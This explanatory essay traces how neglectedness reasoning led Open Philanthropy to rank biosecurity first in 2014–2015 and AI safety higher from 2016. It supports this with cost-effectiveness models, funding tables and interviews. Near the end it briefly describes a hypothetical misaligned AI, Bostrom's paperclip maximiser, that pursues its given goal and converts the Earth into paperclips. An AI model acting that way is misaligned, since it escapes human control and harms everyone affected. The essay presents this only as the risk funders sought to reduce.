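# How neglectedness reasoning shaped longtermist funding for biosecurity and AI safety

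## What a claim of neglectedness says

Neglectedness is a measure of how few resources already go to a problem. Funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, weigh it alongside a problem's importance and tractability when choosing what to fund. Two of the causes they have chosen this way are biosecurity, which covers work against natural pandemics, laboratory accidents, biological weapons and dangerous biological research, and AI safety, the technical and policy work meant to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. A common account of their giving is that AI safety overtook biosecurity because governments already funded biosecurity and almost nobody funded AI safety. Calling a problem neglected implies less than the word suggests, so testing that account requires a clear idea of what the claim does imply,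 as well as dates and spending figures.

The main funder in this history is Open Philanthropy, which was called GiveWell Labs until August 2014 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By November 2025 it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). For most of its history, its judgement about causes mainly guided the couple's giving. In 2025 it also directed over $200 million from other donors, Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a Stanford University centre on philanthropy.

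80,000 Hours focuses on careers rather than grants. It advises people who want to do good through their work and compares the world's problems by how much an additional person could help with each.

Both organisations draw on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Human extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, and there could be a great many of them. On this reasoning, even a small cut in an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential, is very valuable. Alexander Berger (2014), who now runs Coefficient Giving, wrote in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* that the expected harm of even very unlikely catastrophes may be high compared with other problems, depending on how much moral weight one gives to future generations. He was writing about global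 catastrophic risks, a broader category that includes any event bad enough to change the long-term course of civilization for the worse. In *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks*, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2013) thought the odds of extinction over the next hundred years or so were "quite low" but still listed such risks as candidates for funding.

### Where the three criteria came from

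The criteria grew out of a 2012 GiveWell essay, which complained that most large foundations pick their causes "from the heart" and only afterwards become careful, when they consult experts, write a strategy and monitor grantees. GiveWell guessed that the choice of cause accounts for most of the difference in how much good philanthropists do. It then listed the signs of a good cause: a wide gap between the world as it is and the world as it could be, few people in a position to close that gap by other means (such as paying for the remedy themselves or pressing a government to provide it), and few strong funders. GiveWell added that if the funders already in a field keep getting excellent results, that is some reason to think the field has room for more. The later criteria lack this qualification.

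A year later Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, described searching for causes where philanthropic money and presence were unusually low relative to importance, tractability and the available opportunities. The familiar three-part list appeared in May 2014, when Karnofsky, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, assessed possible policy campaigns by how much humanitarian benefit a victory would bring (importance), how likely victory was (tractability), and how much of the existing advocacy pushed for similar goals (crowdedness, the inverse of neglectedness).

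He claimed little precision. He thought his team could tell an enormously important policy area from a reasonably important one, and that from a minor one, but little more. He also saw that the criteria overlap. Gaps in existing efforts are a reason to hope that a newcomer can change things, so a cause may look tractable partly because it is uncrowded. He looked for causes that stood out on one criterion and did at least as well as their rivals on the other two, rather than combining the three into a score. A fairly crowded cause could therefore qualify if every equally important cause was more crowded. Coefficient Giving's present-day guidance is looser still. *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that the organisation now puts significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, and that it will enter a field that is not neglected if the field matters enough.

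The mathematical version came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) considered a research problem that might be easy or extremely hard. Let z be total spending on the problem so far, and let B be the benefit of solving it a year sooner. If an extra dollar raises this year's chance of success by k/z, where k is a constant, then that dollar is worth kB/z. B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce GiveWell's criteria, and he took the resemblance as some evidence that they were robust. The evidence is modest because the resemblance depends on assuming that the chance of success added by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to past spending.

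### Good done per extra dollar

According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the movement's discussion site, Cotton-Barratt also developed the version that 80,000 Hours went on to publish. The definitions in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* are these, with its own terms in brackets:

- **Importance** (scale): how much good solving the whole problem would do.
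- **Tractability** (solvability): what fraction of the remaining problem a doubling of direct effort would solve.
- **Neglectedness**: how many people or dollars already go to the problem.

Written as ratios, the three multiply together:

importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

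"% of the problem solved" is the denominator of the importance ratio and the numerator of the tractability ratio, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness. This leaves good done ÷ extra dollar, which is the marginal value of money spent on the problem, given what others already spend. The neglectedness ratio is higher for fields with less money. One more dollar increases a field's resources by 0.00001% if the field has $10 million, and by a hundredth as much if it has $1 billion.

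*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a 2024 EA Forum essay, points out that the identity holds whatever the relation between money and progress, so a funder can't use it alone to judge the prospects for future work. Few funders could fill it in anyway, and *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* concedes that very few people try to solve the equation. To conclude that a dollar does more good in a cause because little money goes to it, a funder needs a view about how progress responds to spending.

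The usual view is that returns diminish because people take the best opportunities first, leaving worse ones for those who arrive later. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which is extremely effective, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pursue it vigorously, leaving less for a new donor to do. It also holds that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress. Going from $10 million to $20 million would solve as much of a problem as going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

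If each doubling of spending solves the same share s of a problem, the marginal value of spending is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. Progress equals s × log₂(R) plus a constant, where R is the amount spent. The progress from one more dollar is the slope of that curve, s ÷ (R × ln 2), or roughly 1.44 × s ÷ R. If R is a hundred times larger, the next dollar adds a hundredth as much progress.

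In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt proposed this as a "law of logarithmic returns" for any area with many separate problems in it, meaning an observed regularity like Moore's law. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns predict. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show the same pattern. But Cotton-Barratt expected the rule to fail at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher, and at the end, where they may be lower. He cited one study in which the number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields and with its square root in new ones. If one field receives a hundred times the funding of another, logarithmic returns make the next dollar a hundred times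 as productive in the poorer field, while square-root returns make it only ten times as productive. The logarithmic rule has the least support in young fields, and the fields that longtermists find most neglected tend to be young.

His formula also counts everything ever spent on a problem, whereas people who call a problem neglected usually cite one year's spending. Cotton-Barratt showed that annual spending can replace the total if other funders increase their spending at a steady rate and do not react to the newcomer. For example, in a field that spends $10 million a year, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by one ten-millionth of a year.

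The same model may explain why neglectedness so often decides a comparison. Suppose one problem has an even chance of being solved by the time people have spent 100 times what they have spent so far, and another has an even chance only at 10,000 times. In Cotton-Barratt's model, tractability is inversely proportional to the natural logarithm of that multiple. The logarithms are 4.6 and 9.2, so the second problem is half as tractable as the first. He concluded that tractability will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of about ten, unless the problem is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, or certain to stay out of reach for a long time, like sending people to other stars. Spending differs between problems by far more than a factor of ten. 80,000 Hours estimates that about $300 billion a year goes to global health and under $100 million to work against factory farming.

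Importance can differ just as widely, so an extra dollar may still do more good on a well-funded problem. Cotton-Barratt applied his formula to nuclear fusion, which already received $5 billion a year. He assumed that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year and had a 50% chance of happening by the time the world had spent 100 times as much. The formula gave a benefit of $22 for every extra dollar.

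### The greater danger and the better purchase

Extra money can do much less good when spent on the more dangerous of two risks, as a hypothetical example shows. Risk A has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the world spends $1 billion a year preventing it. Risk B has a 1% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe, and the world spends $10 million a year preventing it. Doubling the spending on either risk would remove 1% of that risk.

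| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 3% | 1% |
| Current annual spending | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Share of the risk that a doubling removes | 1% | 1% |
| Risk removed by a doubling, in percentage points | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Risk removed per $1 million, in percentage points | 0.00003 | 0.001 |

A dollar spent on B removes about 33 times as much risk as a dollar spent on A, because B is 100 times as neglected but A is three times as likely.

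The same figures therefore give two correct rankings. A risk ranking orders problems by probability and severity, regardless of who is already working on them, and A comes first. B comes first in a priority ranking, which orders problems by the marginal value of work on them. A funder who prioritizes B is not claiming that B is more likely or more severe than A, and anyone who reads the priority ranking as a risk ranking will get the order backwards.

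A priority ranking can also go out of date, because it depends on what everyone else is spending. With logarithmic returns, B remains the higher priority until spending on it reaches about $333 million a year, after which the next dollar does more good on A. The dangers themselves will have barely changed by then, since five doublings of spending take B from 1% to about 0.95%, and A is still at 3%.

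In an early example from Open Philanthropy, Berger wrote in 2014 that his leading candidates stood out because they had greater potential for the most extreme direct harms than the other risks his team had examined, except nuclear weapons. He left nuclear weapons off the list because he perceived the field as more crowded, not because he judged nuclear war to be a small danger.

How neglected a cause is depends on whose money is counted. Coefficient Giving's 2025 announcement defined neglectedness by the philanthropic resources a cause attracts, while its guide to choosing causes counts attention from donors, businesses and governments. Counting only philanthropy gives the wrong comparison unless tractability is measured against the same total. If governments supply $990 million of the $1 billion spent on risk A, each risk receives $10 million from philanthropy. B then loses its hundredfold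 advantage, and A looks like the better purchase because it is three times as likely. But doubling philanthropic spending on A would raise total spending on it by only 1% and remove about 0.014% of the risk, whereas doubling total spending would remove 1%. With that correction, B is ahead by a factor of about 23. A funder may still have good grounds for considering philanthropy separately because, as Karnofsky noted, it may have things to offer that other interest groups do not. But the funder then has to show what its dollars can do that government dollars cannot, which a low philanthropic total does not show.

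When it estimates neglectedness, 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort, meaning resources that people spend with the intention of solving the problem. It accounts for work that helps by accident in its estimate of tractability. For example, if biomedical research in general has already tried many of the promising approaches to ageing, doubling the small budget of dedicated anti-ageing research will solve less. 80,000 Hours also warns that importance and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. Dividing the harm from all pandemics by the money spent on engineered ones gives a meaningless result. 80,000 Hours admits that it has no general method for problems that will attract much more effort later than they do today.

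### Neglected for bad reasons

The invented case assumed that doubling spending on either risk would remove 1% of it. Low spending may be evidence against that assumption, because other people may have looked at risk B, found nothing useful to do and gone elsewhere. If doubling spending on B would remove only 0.03% of the risk, B loses its advantage. If it would remove only 0.01%, a dollar spent on A does about three times as much good. 80,000 Hours therefore considers neglectedness a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. As an example of neglect for a good reason, it cites ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health but has only a tiny number of institutes working on its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard.

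Longtermists think catastrophic risks are neglected for a specific bad reason. Much of the benefit of averting a catastrophe goes to future generations, who, as Berger observed, cannot hold today's institutions to account. The benefit to people now alive is spread so thinly that no particular group has an incentive to demand protection. Insurers and rich governments, which normally guard against risks, give little attention to events they think very improbable. 80,000 Hours turns this into the rule of thumb that someone who cares about a thing X times as much as the average person should expect to have X times the impact by working on it, as judged by their own values, so the rule will persuade only people who share those values.

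In a market, an opportunity that every investor has passed over is probably a poor one. Coefficient Giving argues that philanthropy works differently because donors follow personal passions, share no common measure of success, and do not run out of money when their grants achieve nothing. If so, the absence of other donors is weak evidence that a cause lacks merit. A lack of concern among people who know the subject well is stronger evidence, and a funder has to explain it before treating the cause's neglect as an opportunity.

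Karnofsky faced this form of the difficulty when considering AI in 2014. In a note he added to Berger's essay, he agreed that the preponderance of expert opinion was a reason to think little preparatory work was worth doing. But he could find no well-resourced, full-time effort to work out what preparations were possible, and he wanted to know whether this absence reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or a failure to act when action might help. He guessed that it was a failure to act.

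## 2013 to early 2015: Open Philanthropy ranks biosecurity first

Karnofsky's note on AI appeared in a June 2014 essay by Berger, who put AI third and would have chosen biosecurity first. Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell, ranked biosecurity first again in early 2015. At the time, the US government was spending billions of dollars a year on biosecurity, while Karnofsky had found no comparable effort on AI. A funder that ranked causes only by how little money they received would have put AI ahead of biosecurity.

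Catastrophic risks came onto the agenda through Karnofsky's thinking about economic development. He believed that development does good on the whole, often in ways nobody expects, but his biggest worry was that people's growing power over their environment might also make a major catastrophe more likely. By March 2014 his team had published 19 "shallow" investigations and two of medium depth, mostly on catastrophic risks and US policy (GiveWell, 2014). A shallow investigation usually gets a fixed amount of time, even if some questions remain unanswered. The team was still learning how to study causes and chose its subjects partly by how easy they looked to investigate at that depth. Berger wrote that it also often picked a risk because it suspected that other philanthropists took little interest in it relative to its importance. Suspected philanthropic neglect therefore influenced which problems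 the team compared, even before it ranked them.

### Four interviews

GiveWell published *Biosecurity*, one of its shallow investigations, in January 2014. The report drew mainly on four interviews from the second half of 2013, and GiveWell called the work "rather cursory". Two of the interviewees were Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, and Tom Inglesby, who ran the UPMC Center for Health Security, a University of Pittsburgh Medical Center group that studied epidemics and biological attacks. The other two came from foundations. Paula Olsiewski worked at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which had recently closed a biosecurity programme, and Jennifer Olsen worked at the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which still had one.

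The four sources were not fully independent. Olsiewski suggested that GiveWell talk to both Inglesby and Osterholm, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013), and she named Inglesby's medical centre as one of Sloan's key grantees. Researchers at Inglesby's centre also produced the estimate of federal spending that GiveWell relied on. People who work in a field or fund it know its gaps better than outsiders do, but they also have reasons to want a new donor.

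GiveWell guessed that natural pandemics posed the largest current threat, as Osterholm had told it, and that new biotechnology could lead to greater risks over the medium or long term. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 50 million people, and Inglesby warned that H5N1 bird flu could be many times worse if it began to spread easily between humans. He put H5N1's fatality rate in healthy people at 50%, compared with 1–2% for the 1918 virus. Osterholm expected the agents that terrorists were most likely to use to harm public health less than a flu pandemic would. Anthrax is not contagious, and the government's stockpile of smallpox vaccine would help control a smallpox release within months.

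GiveWell had reasons to worry about engineered pathogens but had seen no systematic assessment of the danger. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier had announced that his group in Rotterdam had altered H5N1 so that it could infect ferrets, which laboratories use as stand-ins for people. Such research is "dual use", meaning that the same methods can serve medicine or do great harm. GiveWell expected that making a dangerous pathogen would take less training as the technology developed, and thought researchers could conceivably create something significantly more harmful than anything that had evolved naturally. Inglesby thought people should treat the chance of a biological attack or a flu pandemic as indeterminate, not as low. GiveWell also left open how far biosecurity threats currently amounted to a global catastrophic risk.

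Worst-case pandemics are the part of biosecurity that matters most to longtermists, but in January 2014 they were the speculative part of the case for biosecurity. Berger judged the field important because it combined credible, likely present threats with more speculative future ones, and because one fairly coherent programme could address both.

### Who was already paying

Inglesby's centre estimated that the federal government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biodefence in 2012. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received about $1.3 billion of it, primarily for preparedness, and the National Institutes of Health received about the same, primarily for research. Most of the total went to programmes that also had other purposes, such as general disaster preparedness, so it is a poor guide to spending on worst-case pandemics. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, a later copy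 of the January 2014 report, puts spending on programmes devoted exclusively to biodefence at $478.3 million, or about 9% of the total.

Foundations spent far less than the federal government. Sloan put about $44 million into its biosecurity programme between 2000 and 2010, or roughly $4 million a year, and then stopped. The federal total for 2012 was more than a thousand times that yearly average. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had also left the field. Skoll was the only philanthropic funder GiveWell knew of with a dedicated programme, and its tax return showed about $1.5 million of biosecurity spending in 2011. The Gates Foundation had supported some relevant work, and the Rockefeller Foundation had run a $21 million programme for disease surveillance networks from 2008 to 2011.

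Several foundations had left the field, but Sloan's exit was poor evidence that the work was not worth funding, because Sloan typically funds a subject for ten years and moves on. Olsiewski attributed the wider neglect to politics. She told GiveWell that people press for protection after an attack such as the anthrax letters of 2001, and stop when several years pass without another. In GiveWell's *Conversation with Tom Inglesby on October 2, 2013* (2013), Inglesby added that biosecurity had once been neglected because funders interested in security considered it a public health issue, while those interested in public health considered it a security issue. Companies had little incentive to make vaccines and medicines against threats that might never materialise.

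These are bad reasons for neglect in 80,000 Hours' sense, since none of them implies that extra work would be useless. They also suggested that public funding was fragile. Inglesby said that the budgets of federal agencies working on biosecurity had roughly halved over the previous five years and that experienced people were leaving the field.

### The case for advocacy

GiveWell concluded that a new philanthropist would probably fund research and advocacy, and it suspected that some form of advocacy would bring the highest returns because the government was already spending so much. A foundation may affect far more money than it has if it changes how officials spend a large public budget. GiveWell's list of possible projects also included direct work, such as developing broad-spectrum flu vaccines and stockpiling medicines, though a foundation that pays for such work adds very little to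 that budget.

The case for advocacy depends on how long a budget change lasts and how much good the defunded programmes were doing, as an invented example shows. A $5 million grant for vaccine research would add less than 0.1% to federal spending of $5.6 billion. Suppose that spending the $5 million on advocacy instead has a one in ten chance of moving 1% of the federal budget, or $56 million, from useless programmes to good ones for a year. On average, the grant would redirect $5.6 million, only slightly more than it cost. If the change lasted ten years, the average would be $56 million, and advocacy would clearly be better. But if the programmes that lost money were half as good as those that gained it, a one-year change would be worth only $2.8 million on average, less than spending the $5 million directly.

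A large public budget therefore makes advocacy attractive only if officials are spending it badly and a small donor has a fair chance of changing their minds for a long time. As evidence that the money could achieve more, GiveWell cited a 2011 report by the Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center, which gave American preparedness for a global biological crisis an F on five of seven criteria. Poor grades are better evidence of gaps than of a donor's ability to close them. GiveWell thought further research would probably find opportunities for a philanthropist, but admitted that it had no strong sense of which interventions were available.

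Sloan's record was the best evidence that a foundation could influence the government. Sloan had worked to prevent people from ordering the DNA of dangerous viruses by post and had sponsored the Fink Committee report on which kinds of experiment are potentially dangerous. Olsiewski told GiveWell that the government developed guidance for tracking sales of potentially dangerous DNA partly because of Sloan's work. The foundation had also helped to interest the FBI in synthetic biology. It did all this by supplying information to the public and to academics, without lobbying. Olsiewski's account is evidence that a programme costing about $4 million a year could affect public policy, though she was describing her own foundation's success and claimed only part of the credit.

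Inglesby's interview suggests that foundation money could support independent research that government money could not. His centre had 28 staff and a budget of about $6 million a year, much of it from the Defense Department and other federal agencies, which paid outside groups for work that the government needed. He told GiveWell that as foundations withdrew, researchers were losing the ability to do independent work that might inform the government's own. For instance, his centre had examined why so few diagnostic tests for infectious diseases reached the market. It noted that the government often paid for the early science but not for manufacturing, and it suggested how officials could change their investments. A foundation is more likely than a government agency to fund criticism of the agency's spending.

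### Berger's order of preference

By June 2014 the team had held more conversations about biosecurity, and Berger named the causes he would choose "if I had to pick today". He put biosecurity first, then geoengineering research and governance, and then possibly risks from AI. He warned that colleagues might disagree and that he did not have high confidence in the list.

He first assessed catastrophic risks as a group against the three criteria. He judged them important and neglected, but expected them to be hard to reduce. Catastrophes are so rare that people have little experience of them, and a philanthropist would struggle to know whether a grant was helping. He tentatively concluded that the risks' importance and neglectedness outweighed their low tractability.

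Berger then ranked natural risks below human-made ones. *Homo sapiens* has existed for several hundred thousand years. If the species had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 30 of those periods would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Its survival suggests that the natural risk is lower than that, but history is a poor guide to technologies that are only decades old or do not exist yet. Berger acknowledged that this kind of reasoning is suspect, because only a surviving species can do it, but estimates for particular risks supported the same conclusion. NASA had tracked 93% of the asteroids large enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe, which left a risk of about 1 in 100,000 for the next century. Volcanic eruptions were a greater worry, with up to a 1% chance per century of one large enough to cause major crop failures, but nobody could prevent an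 eruption and forecasts were limited. He thought antibiotic resistance was unlikely to threaten civilization, since people had lived without antibiotics until about 1940.

GiveWell still believed that flu pandemics were the greatest current biological threat, so they were the main reason to see biological risk as a present danger. But flu pandemics are natural risks, and the argument from human survival applies to them as much as to volcanoes. The case for ranking biological risk among the most extreme risks therefore depended on engineered pathogens.

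In assessing crowdedness, Berger counted philanthropic and government money separately. He described biosecurity as a field with about $5 billion of federal funding in 2012 and little from foundations. He thought the distinction was "at least potentially meaningful" because governments and philanthropists have different incentives and constraints, and especially because philanthropic money might influence a much larger amount of government money. The $5 billion therefore counted partly in biosecurity's favour, because a small donor could help to direct it.

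Berger's view of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, shows that he did not rank causes by total spending alone. His team's rough survey found about $10 million a year of identifiable research funding worldwide, mostly from governments, and no foundation committed to the subject. Biosecurity received about 500 times as much from the US government alone, yet Berger put it first. He was wary of geoengineering research because it might weaken support for cutting emissions, though he thought that relatively unlikely.

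Berger's doubts about AI had more to do with expert opinion than with money. Most academic AI researchers seemed not to regard the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed and thought there was important work to do immediately. Berger had seen no rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that supported the prevailing lack of concern, and he thought funding one could be valuable even if it concluded that the majority was right. He guessed that if Open Philanthropy did take up AI, it would spend less on it than on biosecurity or geoengineering.

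In a note that Berger included in this discussion, Karnofsky ranked AI higher "to a fairly substantial degree". Karnofsky thought the stakes were large enough to justify work even if it was relatively unlikely to have any impact, and he hoped to make AI a priority if the lack of activity turned out to be a mistake. The two men agreed that few people were preparing for powerful AI. They disagreed about how much a very large possible harm should count when the chance of reducing it looked small, which is a question of importance and tractability.

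Karnofsky's view did not yet set the organisation's direction. In October, *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (Karnofsky, 2014) named biosecurity and geoengineering as the top contenders and listed AI among the causes still under investigation. Howie Lempel, who led the work on catastrophic risks, was studying the two leading causes in relative depth and could make preliminary grants in them, while AI received a lighter inquiry. The team therefore knew more about what it could fund in biosecurity than in AI when it drew up its next ranking.

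### Nuclear security as a comparison

Berger had left nuclear weapons off his list because he considered the field more crowded, although governments also spend heavily on nuclear weapons policy and a foundation might hope to influence that spending too. He had the impression that philanthropists spent tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security, and he knew of no other catastrophic risk except climate change on which they spent as much as $10 million. Olsiewski had also believed that nuclear risks received more funding than biological ones.

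The presence of other philanthropists therefore counted against nuclear security, because they could already pay for the kind of advocacy that nobody was funding on a similar scale in biosecurity. Philanthropic funding for nuclear security was perhaps ten times that for biosecurity, a far smaller gap than the one in government spending between biosecurity and geoengineering, which Berger had been willing to overlook. He was not certain that existing donors had covered everything, and he listed possible gaps in nuclear security funding among the questions to answer before making a commitment.

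By early 2015 his colleagues had looked into it further and concluded that few opportunities remained. Some experts had told them that advocacy in the United States was underfunded. Policy work in other countries received little funding, but Open Philanthropy expected it to be very difficult.

### The early 2015 ranking

For 2014, the team aimed to make substantial commitments to causes, each likely to require several years of staff time and $5–30 million a year. In early 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* replaced this goal with a longer list of prioritized causes and a plan to be close to at least one "big bet" within six months. A big bet meant a grant of $5 million or more, or a full-time hire. The highest priority was to hire someone for biosecurity.

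The first argument for that choice was that biosecurity was a large and complicated field, in which a funder could work with local, national and international bodies, and the team thought a specialist would handle it best. The public money in the field gave philanthropy something to leverage, but it also made the cause more complex. Some projects might prepare for both natural and engineered pandemics. Visible short-term benefits could help sustain such work, but GiveWell also saw a danger that a programme would drift from its long-term purpose.

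On importance, the team saw biosecurity as the risk on its list most likely to cause a massive global disruption to civilization, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". On tractability, it was fairly convinced that there were real opportunities to improve preparedness. On crowdedness, it could not predict whether the Ebola outbreak in West Africa would bring major new funding, but it would have been surprised if other donors soon took up most of the promising opportunities.

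A public spreadsheet accompanied the update, with a priority from 1 (highest) to 5 for most causes and informal ratings of the risk and of what philanthropy could do about it:

| Cause | Priority | Risk level | Opportunities for philanthropy | Need for a full-time specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Relatively strong | Very high |
| AI | 2 | High | Highly uncertain | Low |
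| Geoengineering | 2 | Medium-high | Possibly very strong | Medium |
| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | Medium-low | Relatively strong | Very low |
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Not many suitable ones left | High |
| Climate change (other than geoengineering) | 4 | Medium-high | Not many suitable ones left | High |
| Antibiotic resistance | 5 | Low | Relatively strong | Not applicable |

The team's priorities depended on both the level of risk and the quality of the opportunities. Geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances from the sun that can damage power grids, ranked above nuclear weapons although the team considered the storms less dangerous. Antibiotic resistance had the same rating for opportunities as biosecurity but came last because the risk was low.

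The risk ratings were coarse. The team described an engineered pandemic as "highly uncertain but quite plausible" over the next hundred years, and a powerful AI agent with misaligned values as "highly uncertain but plausible". It called some other scenarios "somewhat conjunctive". When a reader asked GiveWell what that meant, Karnofsky replied that such a scenario needs more than one fairly specific event to happen together, which makes it less likely, other things being equal. He added that in the most uncertain cases, this was most of what the team had to go on. A one-step difference on such a scale is weak evidence, but AI and biosecurity received the same overall risk level and differed in what the team thought it could fund.

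### AI after Musk's $10 million

Open Philanthropy had begun investigating AI in 2014, hoping to learn what mainstream computer scientists thought of arguments like those in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It paused when it heard that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, was planning a conference on the subject. Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended for Open Philanthropy, and the conference changed the team's view considerably. An open letter that followed made it fairly clear to the team that a wide range of experts saw real risks in AI and believed that meaningful research could begin at once. This largely answered Berger's worry about expert opinion. GiveWell now called the cause "highly important and worthy of investment".

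Elon Musk then committed $10 million to fund such research. The team wrote that it was still unsure how crowded to consider the field, and it planned to follow what the Future of Life Institute funded and what gaps remained.

Musk's $10 million commitment cast doubt on AI's neglectedness, while $5.6 billion in federal biodefence funding did not stop Open Philanthropy from ranking biosecurity first. One reason is that Musk's commitment was very large relative to existing spending in the field. With logarithmic returns, adding $10 million to a field that has been spending $2 million a year makes the next dollar one sixth as productive as before. Musk was also paying for the same work that Open Philanthropy would have funded, whereas Open Philanthropy could have directed advocacy at the federal agencies.

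Even after a sixfold fall, AI would have been far less crowded than biosecurity by total spending. The bigger problem was that so few people were working on AI risk. The team called the field "relatively thin" and did not know what giving opportunities would remain once Musk's money had been given out. A donor can call a field neglected based on its budget alone, but can't fund it without researchers and organisations able to use a grant. Geoengineering had the same problem. A specialist there might have had to persuade people to enter the field before there was anyone to fund, and GiveWell was unsure whether this would be wise or efficient.

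In early 2015, AI's extreme neglect therefore counted partly against it. Biosecurity was an established field with many known gaps, and philanthropists had largely left it. The spreadsheet listed the goal for biosecurity as hiring someone to work on it, and the goal for AI as monitoring the cause. Open Philanthropy produced a fuller report on AI later that year and decided in 2016 to give the cause much greater weight.

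## 2015 to 2017: AI becomes the larger bet

After putting biosecurity first in early 2015, Open Philanthropy spent a year finding out whether AI offered anything worth funding. In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI would take more of senior staff's time that year than any other cause. Spending on AI safety had nearly doubled between 2014 and 2015, so the field was becoming less neglected while Open Philanthropy's interest in it grew.

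### The 2015 report

GiveWell published *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* in August 2015. It was a shallow investigation, like the biosecurity report of January 2014. The team had spoken to three computer science professors in early 2014, including Stuart Russell, and had since attended the Future of Life Institute's conference. The team also relied on two scientific advisers: Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the technology company Baidu.

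GiveWell described two main dangers. People might use advanced AI as a weapon or a means of social control, or they might lose control of a powerful system whose goals conflicted with human interests. In Bostrom's example, an AI that runs a factory with the sole aim of making as many paperclips as possible ends up converting the Earth into paperclips. It does harm because it pursues the exact goal its programmers gave it, even if it understands what people want. GiveWell did not know when such systems might exist, whether they would act as independent agents or how quickly they would overtake humans, but it concluded that a plausible risk with such large stakes was worth preparing for.

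The open letter that followed the conference covered so many issues that GiveWell could not tell how many signatories worried about losing control of AI. GiveWell saw reason for concern either way. The signatories might be worried about that risk, or they might have signed without much thought, which could mean that people well placed to examine the danger were failing to do so. In 2014, Berger had treated researchers' lack of concern as a reason to give AI less weight, whereas GiveWell now treated a lack of engagement as a reason to give it more.

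The response to the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals also eased the team's earlier worry that the AI safety field was too small to absorb grants. About 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million, ten times what Musk had given. The applications showed that researchers would accept money for this work, but were little evidence of how good the work would be. GiveWell also found it intuitively plausible that progress on certain technical problems would reduce the risk. Examples included getting systems to learn human values or to recognise when their predictions might be badly wrong.

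The main objection was that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. Although AI safety was neglected in 2015, many other people might be working on it by the time the risks were close, which could make early efforts redundant. GiveWell replied that some risks could arrive sooner, and that a research field might need years to mature before anyone built advanced AI. It did not claim to know whether work done in 2015 would help.

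### A field of a few million dollars

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later copy of the report, has a table of five organisations, with budget or revenue figures for only two. The Future of Humanity Institute had a 2013 budget of about £700,000 (roughly $1 million), which also paid for work on other risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised $1.24 million in 2014. It had raised slightly more in 2013 because of a single donation of about $525,000. The other three were new, and the team had no figures for them.

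A fuller series begins in 2014 with AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post that estimates spending by organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence:

| Year | Spending on AI safety | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost all to the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Growth mostly at MIRI and among the first researchers in industry |
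| 2016 | $6.56 million | Growth from Future of Life Institute grants and hiring in industry |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | New academic centres expected |

These are rough estimates, and the author described the 2017 forecast as a very loose guess. The series counts money in the year researchers did the work. It assumes that the Future of Life Institute's grantees spent none of their grants in 2015 and 37% in 2016, so Musk's gift barely affects the figures until a year after he announced it. The series excludes mainstream computer science that might turn out to be relevant.

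Spending also grew faster than the number of people. AI Impacts estimated that each researcher in industry cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. Several key researchers had moved from non-profits to the AI companies Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A researcher who left a modestly funded non-profit for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much without doing any more research.

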